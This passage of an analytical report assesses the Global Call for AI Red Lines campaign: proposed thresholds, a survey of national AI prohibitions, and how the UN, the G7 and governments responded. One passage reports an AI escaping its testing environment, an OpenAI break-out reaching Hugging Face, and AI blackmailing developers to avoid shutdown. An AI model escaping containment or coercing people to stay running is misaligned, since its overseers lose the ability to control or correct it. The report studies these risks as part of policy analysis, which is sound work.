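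| Autonomous weapons and escalation | A human must confirm every lethal attack | Inspectors cannot easily tell real review from rubber-stamping |
| Human rights and justice | AI must not decide criminal sentences | Companies invoke trade secrecy to avoid explaining decisions |

Some of these lines are much more concrete than the campaign's examples. An inspector with enough access could check whether a model updates its own weights. But a broad ban on models that do this could also cover a spam filter that learns from each day's mail, and it would miss a company whose AI designs the next model and trains it in the usual way. The participants also discussed automatic restrictions on models that reach certain abilities, but the thresholds were "yet to be defined".

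CeSIA's research agenda presented a February 2026 workshop, held during the Paris conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, as a way to propose consensus thresholds. According to Schwab and colleagues, the experts there identified three requirements for enforceable red lines: agreement on thresholds, the means to verify compliance, and diplomatic coalitions. Agreement on thresholds was evidently still missing.

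The organisers say that the same six domains "surfaced independently" at every workshop: weapons uplift, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, loss of control, the manipulation of large populations, and harm to children. All six appear in the Athens results, but participants there also named critical infrastructure, which could perhaps fit under cyberattacks, and human rights and justice, which fits none of the six. Leaving out human rights is a large omission, given that Global Partners Digital defines red lines as bans on AI that poses an unacceptable risk to human rights.

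"Independently" is also too strong, because people who start from the same letter may well name the same risks. The organisers chose the Athens participants and designed the session to build on the Global Call. AI Safety Connect announced that the Delhi workshop of February 2026, part of an invitation-only event, would build on it too. Anyone who had read the Call had already seen warnings about engineered pandemics, loss of human control and the manipulation of "individuals including children". The Future Society also lists the same six domains on its programme page, but the page is undated, so it doesn't show which list came first.

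The workshops seem to have influenced the campaign. Its new example on children closely follows the Athens recommendations, including the argument that harms to children build up over time.

The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), an organisation of national parliaments, says that independent expert assessments identify four main concerns: offensive cyber capabilities, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. All four are among the campaign's six, which gives the campaign's list some outside support. However, the IPU also cites the Global Call, so its list is not entirely separate evidence.

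### What governments have already banned

Existing law is a harder test of agreement, because lawmakers had to agree on its wording. Schwab and colleagues looked for rules on general-purpose AI (models that can do many different tasks) in twenty jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer, including the EU, Japan, Kenya and Peru. They read laws, guidelines, strategies and bills published by 30 July 2026. They used an AI model to help find and classify relevant passages, then checked these against the original texts. Outside experts reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction.

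The study has links to the campaign. One of its five authors works for The Future Society, Iliadis commented on it, and Segerie helped verify the findings. But its results cast doubt on the idea that governments already agree on red lines.

Of the 127 prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues found, one concerns CBRN weapons and none concerns offensive cyber capabilities. They excluded military and national security rules, so their count doesn't cover autonomous weapons. The prohibitions cluster in manipulation, children's safety and human rights, where older laws already banned similar conduct. Prohibitions on loss of control are rarer, and nearly three-quarters of them come from the United Arab Emirates.

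Schwab and colleagues do not count the jurisdictions with binding provisions in each of the campaign's six domains, but their other figures limit what those counts could be. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have written no binding rules of their own on general-purpose AI, although EU law applies in two of them, France and Germany. At most one jurisdiction can have a binding prohibition aimed at CBRN uplift from such AI, and none has one on offensive cyber capabilities.

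The study counts only rules that address AI, so these figures leave out ordinary criminal law. A statute against making chemical weapons, for example, applies whether or not the culprit used a chatbot. This makes the near-absence of CBRN prohibitions less alarming than it looks, and gives some support to the Athens participants who wanted to build on existing weapons law.

The wording is a bigger problem for the campaign. Ninety of the prohibitions target a use of AI, 24 target a capability and 13 target a harmful outcome, and none states a capability threshold at which it takes effect. More than half do not specify how to detect a breach. On loss of control, the texts share no common line that negotiators could simply copy. Emirati ethics guidelines rule out AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people, New South Wales limits self-replication and calls for a kill switch, India calls for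 human approval of critical actions, and the EU's code sets out when developers should not proceed.

The campaign's six domains cover 43 per cent of the prohibitions, compared with 54 per cent for the Athens list. The difference is mainly because the Athens list covers human rights, including eight bans in the EU AI Act on practices such as scraping facial images. The six domains therefore omit the largest body of binding AI prohibitions in the study, although the campaign's examples include mass surveillance.

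### The statement of September 2026

A year after the launch, the organisers put the danger of AI that improves itself ahead of the others. CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), published on 24 September, urges governments to limit this recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". It argues that AI already advances faster than institutions can respond, and that self-improving AI would widen the gap. By 28 September, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed.

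The signatories object that companies set, measure and judge their own limits. They want governments to turn those limits into "a common, independently verified threshold". An independent authority would require developers to show that their most capable systems are safe, including those they use only internally. Auditors would decide what to test and could publish their findings. Companies would have to report serious incidents quickly.

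This partly answers the charge of vagueness. CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect now name a particular danger, a source for the threshold and a way to check it. But they leave governments to set the threshold, so they don't provide the identifiable trigger that Habryka asked for. The company limits that CeSIA quoted in 2025 ranged from a twofold to a fivefold increase in the speed of progress. The three groups also don't explain how anyone would establish that self-improvement had become safe, which would determine when the limit ends.

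## What have CeSIA and its partners done to win government agreement, and how have governments responded?

On 24 September 2025, two days after the campaign's launch, Yoshua Bengio raised the Global Call at a UN Security Council debate on AI and international peace and security, chaired by South Korea. Bengio, a computer scientist who signed the call, chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on advanced AI. In one of the opening briefings, he told the Council that the signatories "came together to support the establishment of international red lines", according to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), a machine transcript of the debate.

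Bengio gave the red lines one sentence in a speech that was mostly about the concentration of power, misuse and loss of control. He proposed no particular line and did not mention the campaign's deadline. He spent longer arguing that technology is needed to verify agreements because "countries may not trust each other". Still, this is the clearest case of the campaign's message reaching governments, because his remarks are public.

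### Did the Security Council back red lines?

Segerie claimed that almost all members favoured AI regulation or red lines, and reported that Guterres had opened the session with "a firm call to action for red lines". Guterres did not use the term, but he asked for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control, and for a binding treaty on them by 2026. Such a ban is in substance a red line, and is one of the campaign's own examples. But the demand was older than the Global Call, since Guterres introduced it with the words "I reiterate my call".

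China and France, Segerie's two examples of supportive members, also focused mainly on weapons. France agreed with Guterres that no autonomous weapon should make life-or-death decisions. China wanted to prevent such weapons from emerging, though it added more generally that AI must stay under human control. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025), an Arms Control Association account, reports the same emphasis. Many speakers, including South Korea's President Lee Jae Myung and Britain's deputy prime minister David Lammy, called for formal measures on military AI. Pakistan's defence minister said that autonomous weapons had already been used in his country's conflict with India that May.

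"AI regulation or red lines" is so broad that it probably fits most of the speeches, but it does not show that the speakers agreed on how to regulate AI. *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*, from the civil society digital policy project CADE, notes that members disagreed over whether governance should be centralised or left to individual countries. In the UK government's *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security* (2025), the "only one way forward" is resilience, which Lammy explained as learning to use AI tools and embedding them safely in society. Such speeches do not show what limits Britain or France would accept on AI self-replication, or on the help a chatbot may give someone who wants to make a pathogen.

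The United States was the clear exception. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance". Segerie argued that this did not rule out every international norm, and pointed to Trump's plan for an AI system to help verify the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States had also agreed with China in 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, which supports his argument. But Kratsios's objection applies directly to the organisers' proposal for an international body to inspect AI companies, so the United States might accept some red lines but reject international enforcement.

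### The planned route to an agreement

On the Global Call for AI Red Lines website, the organisers set out a plan that runs from the India summit in February 2026 to a resolution or joint statement at the end of the year. A group of willing countries would promote red lines in the G7, the G20 and BRICS (a group of large emerging economies). The UN Scientific Panel would publish a brief on which lines are clear and verifiable. States would endorse some initial lines at the India summit, and the UN Global Dialogue would record a fuller set in an outcome document in July.

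The timetable depended on a panel that did not yet exist. When Guterres addressed the Security Council, he had not yet opened nominations for its forty seats. After the Security Council debate, Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* remarked that many UN procedures date from "an era of telegrams". The panel presented its first report on 6 July 2026, more than four months after the summit that the organisers had hoped would build on its work.

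The panel's report does not seem to have supplied the brief that the organisers wanted. Guterres, in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, drew three warnings from it, about the speed of AI's spread, the concentration of power in a few companies and countries, and the erosion of truth, but none of these is a proposed prohibition. There was also no formal way for such a brief to enter the talks. Costa Rica's science minister Paula Bogantes Zamora and Rebecca Finlay of the non-profit Partnership on AI, who co-led the Dialogue's work on safe AI, complained in a Fortune article that scientists and diplomats work on separate tracks with "no structured way to talk to one another" (Finlay (2026), in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*).

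At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. The organisers' fairly modest aim for the India summit in Delhi was for states to turn those promises into shared thresholds for national regulation and public purchasing. The organisers' account of the campaign's progress includes a workshop they held during the summit. They mention no endorsement of red lines by the governments there, which they would surely have advertised. Global Partners Digital warned after the summit that AI governance was "drifting into a void".

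### What came out of Geneva

More than 3,000 people took part in the UN Global Dialogue in July, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The organisers had hoped that the Dialogue would lead a worldwide consultation to define red lines.

The outcome was a summary by the two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas in which they saw "emerging convergence": AI's promise for development, the gaps between countries in computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation. Red lines are not among them. The closest point is that protecting children "must be considered" throughout an AI system's life, but this does not prohibit anything. Because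 the summary records the co-chairs' own observations, it would not have bound governments even if it had listed bans.

Civil society groups had pressed for more. Global Partners Digital went to Geneva to call for red lines. The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), written jointly by five coalitions, urged the co-chairs to call for "clear prohibitions or moratoria" in their summary. Its candidates included biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and AI that meaningfully increases chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. These overlap a good deal with the campaign's examples, but the coalitions would have had grounds for their demand without the Global Call, because they based it on human rights law and on a 2024 General Assembly resolution, which they read as already calling for such prohibitions.

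The Dialogue was also a poor place to negotiate bans. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, a month before the campaign's launch, to "exchange best practices" and "foster common approaches", according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. It covers only civilian AI, so the campaign was working through a forum that could not take up the two red lines with the most support from governments. Those concern autonomous weapons, where Security Council members had come closest to endorsing a red line, and the control of nuclear weapons, where the United States and China already agree. The next session is on 3–4 May 2027, four months after the campaign's deadline.

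Guterres did use the term in Geneva, where "red lines" was the second of his four priorities. He meant that AI must never strip away dignity or entrench discrimination, and that humans must make the important decisions in justice, healthcare and policing. The campaign may have helped popularise the phrase between his two speeches, but he did not mention the Global Call, and he traced the UN's work on AI to his own advisory body and two agreements states reached in 2024. His red lines are also closer to the human rights bans that Global Partners Digital wants than to limits on what AI systems can do. He discussed the most advanced systems separately, under safety, where he called for "common baselines" and common ways to evaluate and verify risks.

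### Workshops, diplomats and parliaments

The organisers report that they have been in contact with diplomats from over twenty countries and held six workshops in six months, two in Paris and one each in New York, London, Singapore and Delhi. They do not name the countries or describe any promises the diplomats made.

The organisers are more specific about the workshops, which they say drew representatives from the EU, Britain, Brazil, India, Singapore, Japan, Canada, Denmark and UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency. In his CV, Segerie (2026) lists officials from seven of these nine at the Delhi workshop alone, so much of the geographical range may come from a single event. The most important absences are the American and Chinese governments. The organisers say researchers from AI companies "in both the US and the East" came, but companies cannot sign a treaty.

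The London event shows the kind of access the organisers have. *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (The Future Society, 2026) lists among the speakers Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, India's high commissioner to Britain, and an adviser at the European Commission's AI Office. The OECD and UNESCO were partners. Finlay also spoke there, seven months before she helped lead the talks on safe AI in Geneva. She and Bogantes Zamora now want independent testers to check new AI systems against "agreed thresholds" before release, which the Global Call's supporters would welcome. Her contact with the organisers doesn't show where the idea came from, since independent testing was a common proposal long before the London meeting.

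UNESCO offers better evidence of influence. According to the organisers, its AI ethics observatory made red lines the theme of one subgroup in a new network of civil society organisations and academics. The subgroup has held events and studied earlier proposals for governing unacceptable risks. Its members do not represent governments, so its work is not a position of UNESCO's member states. Parliaments are closer to government decisions, and the Inter-Parliamentary Union has cited the Global Call, but the Union cannot commit any government to a treaty.

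The G7 was the most likely forum for a coalition of willing states, because France holds the G7 presidency until the end of 2026 and named AI safety as a priority in February. One of the six workshops was part of a conference at Sciences Po in Paris that carried the G7 label. The organisers describe the French presidency as an opportunity but do not claim that any G7 government has adopted a red line.

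Some of the organisers' other signs of progress are weaker. They say the 2026 International AI Safety Report recognised red lines as an emerging governance concept, but this is hardly independent recognition, since Bengio chairs the report and its scientific lead, Sören Mindermann, also signed the Global Call. In an answer about what has happened since the launch, the organisers list China's Premier Li Qiang, US Vice President Vance and Pope Francis as supporters of "binding international guardrails on AI". Francis died in April 2025, five months before the launch. They do not quote Vance, and his support for binding rules would be hard to reconcile with what Kratsios told the Security Council.

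### A treaty or gradual alignment?

According to The Future Society, experts at the London workshop, part of the Athens Roundtable series, broadly agreed that governments should not wait for an ambitious treaty and that the most practical course was to gradually align existing rules. Economic and geopolitical competition made governments likely to avoid binding international limits.

The participants suggested several ways to do this. Governments could write red lines into AI purchase contracts or financing conditions. UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, could draft model laws for countries to adapt. Regulators could coordinate their use of data protection, consumer and competition law. Participants also discussed a market in licensed inspectors, in which governments would set the acceptable level of risk, private certifiers would test the models, and a company that failed could lose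 its licence to operate. They still thought summits were useful for launching particular red lines, with enforcement to follow.

The organisers can reply that a treaty and gradual alignment are compatible, and they call their own steps "complementary pathways". Gradual alignment can also begin without American consent, which is a great advantage. A purchasing rule in Brazil or Japan would apply to any foreign developer that wanted the contract.

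This route would do much less about dangers that arise before a company has anything to sell. A laboratory can use AI to build better AI entirely in-house, where another country's purchasing rules would not apply. The organisers put this danger, known as recursive self-improvement, first in their September 2026 statement, and the participants thought that any universal red line on loss of control would need coordination between the United States and China. So this route, though more practicable, suits children's safety or surveillance better than the risks that worry the organisers most.

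### The statements of autumn 2026

On 7 September 2026, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights made the official request that comes closest so far to the campaign's own. In *HRC63*, his opening speech to the Human Rights Council, Türk (2026) said that "at a minimum" the countries hosting AI and those in its supply chains should "come together around agreed red lines". He also asked for independent verification and warned that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence.

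But Türk did not mention the Global Call. He cited the concerns of industry insiders, and AI that escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, connects the escape example to the OpenAI break-out in July, which reached the AI company Hugging Face. That incident is a more obvious prompt for the speech than the Global Call, which was published the previous year, although Türk may have taken his wording from the campaign. He can urge states to act but cannot bind them. He also said he would write to the AI companies directly.

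Other leaders had similar reasons to speak up that autumn. By late September, as Finlay and Bogantes Zamora noted, the heads of several AI companies were publicly calling for slower development. More than 27 heads of state and government signed a declaration on the control of frontier AI (the most capable systems), which is a political commitment and not legally binding. Because governments had so many other reasons to move in the same direction, the fact that these statements came after the Global Call is weak evidence that it caused them.

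The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November, came closest to the coalition the organisers had imagined. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and none of the shared risk thresholds that are the Global Call's central demand. CeSIA lobbied in Paris, but it is unclear how much this influenced the text.

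Two weeks later, on 23 November, Guterres asked countries in a speech in Barbados to take no more than a year to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. Al Jazeera covered the request in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The request does not bind any government, and its deadline falls almost a year after the campaign's. He probably would not have needed to make it if states were about to open treaty negotiations. The United States hosts the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December, the last big meeting that the London participants had marked for 2026.

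Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would use it to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office, he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Both points are close to the campaign's concern with loss of control. So far, the Compact is only one government's proposal and binds no other state, and Burnham would have to persuade a G20 that includes both the United States and China. He has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, so British legislation may have to wait for those talks.
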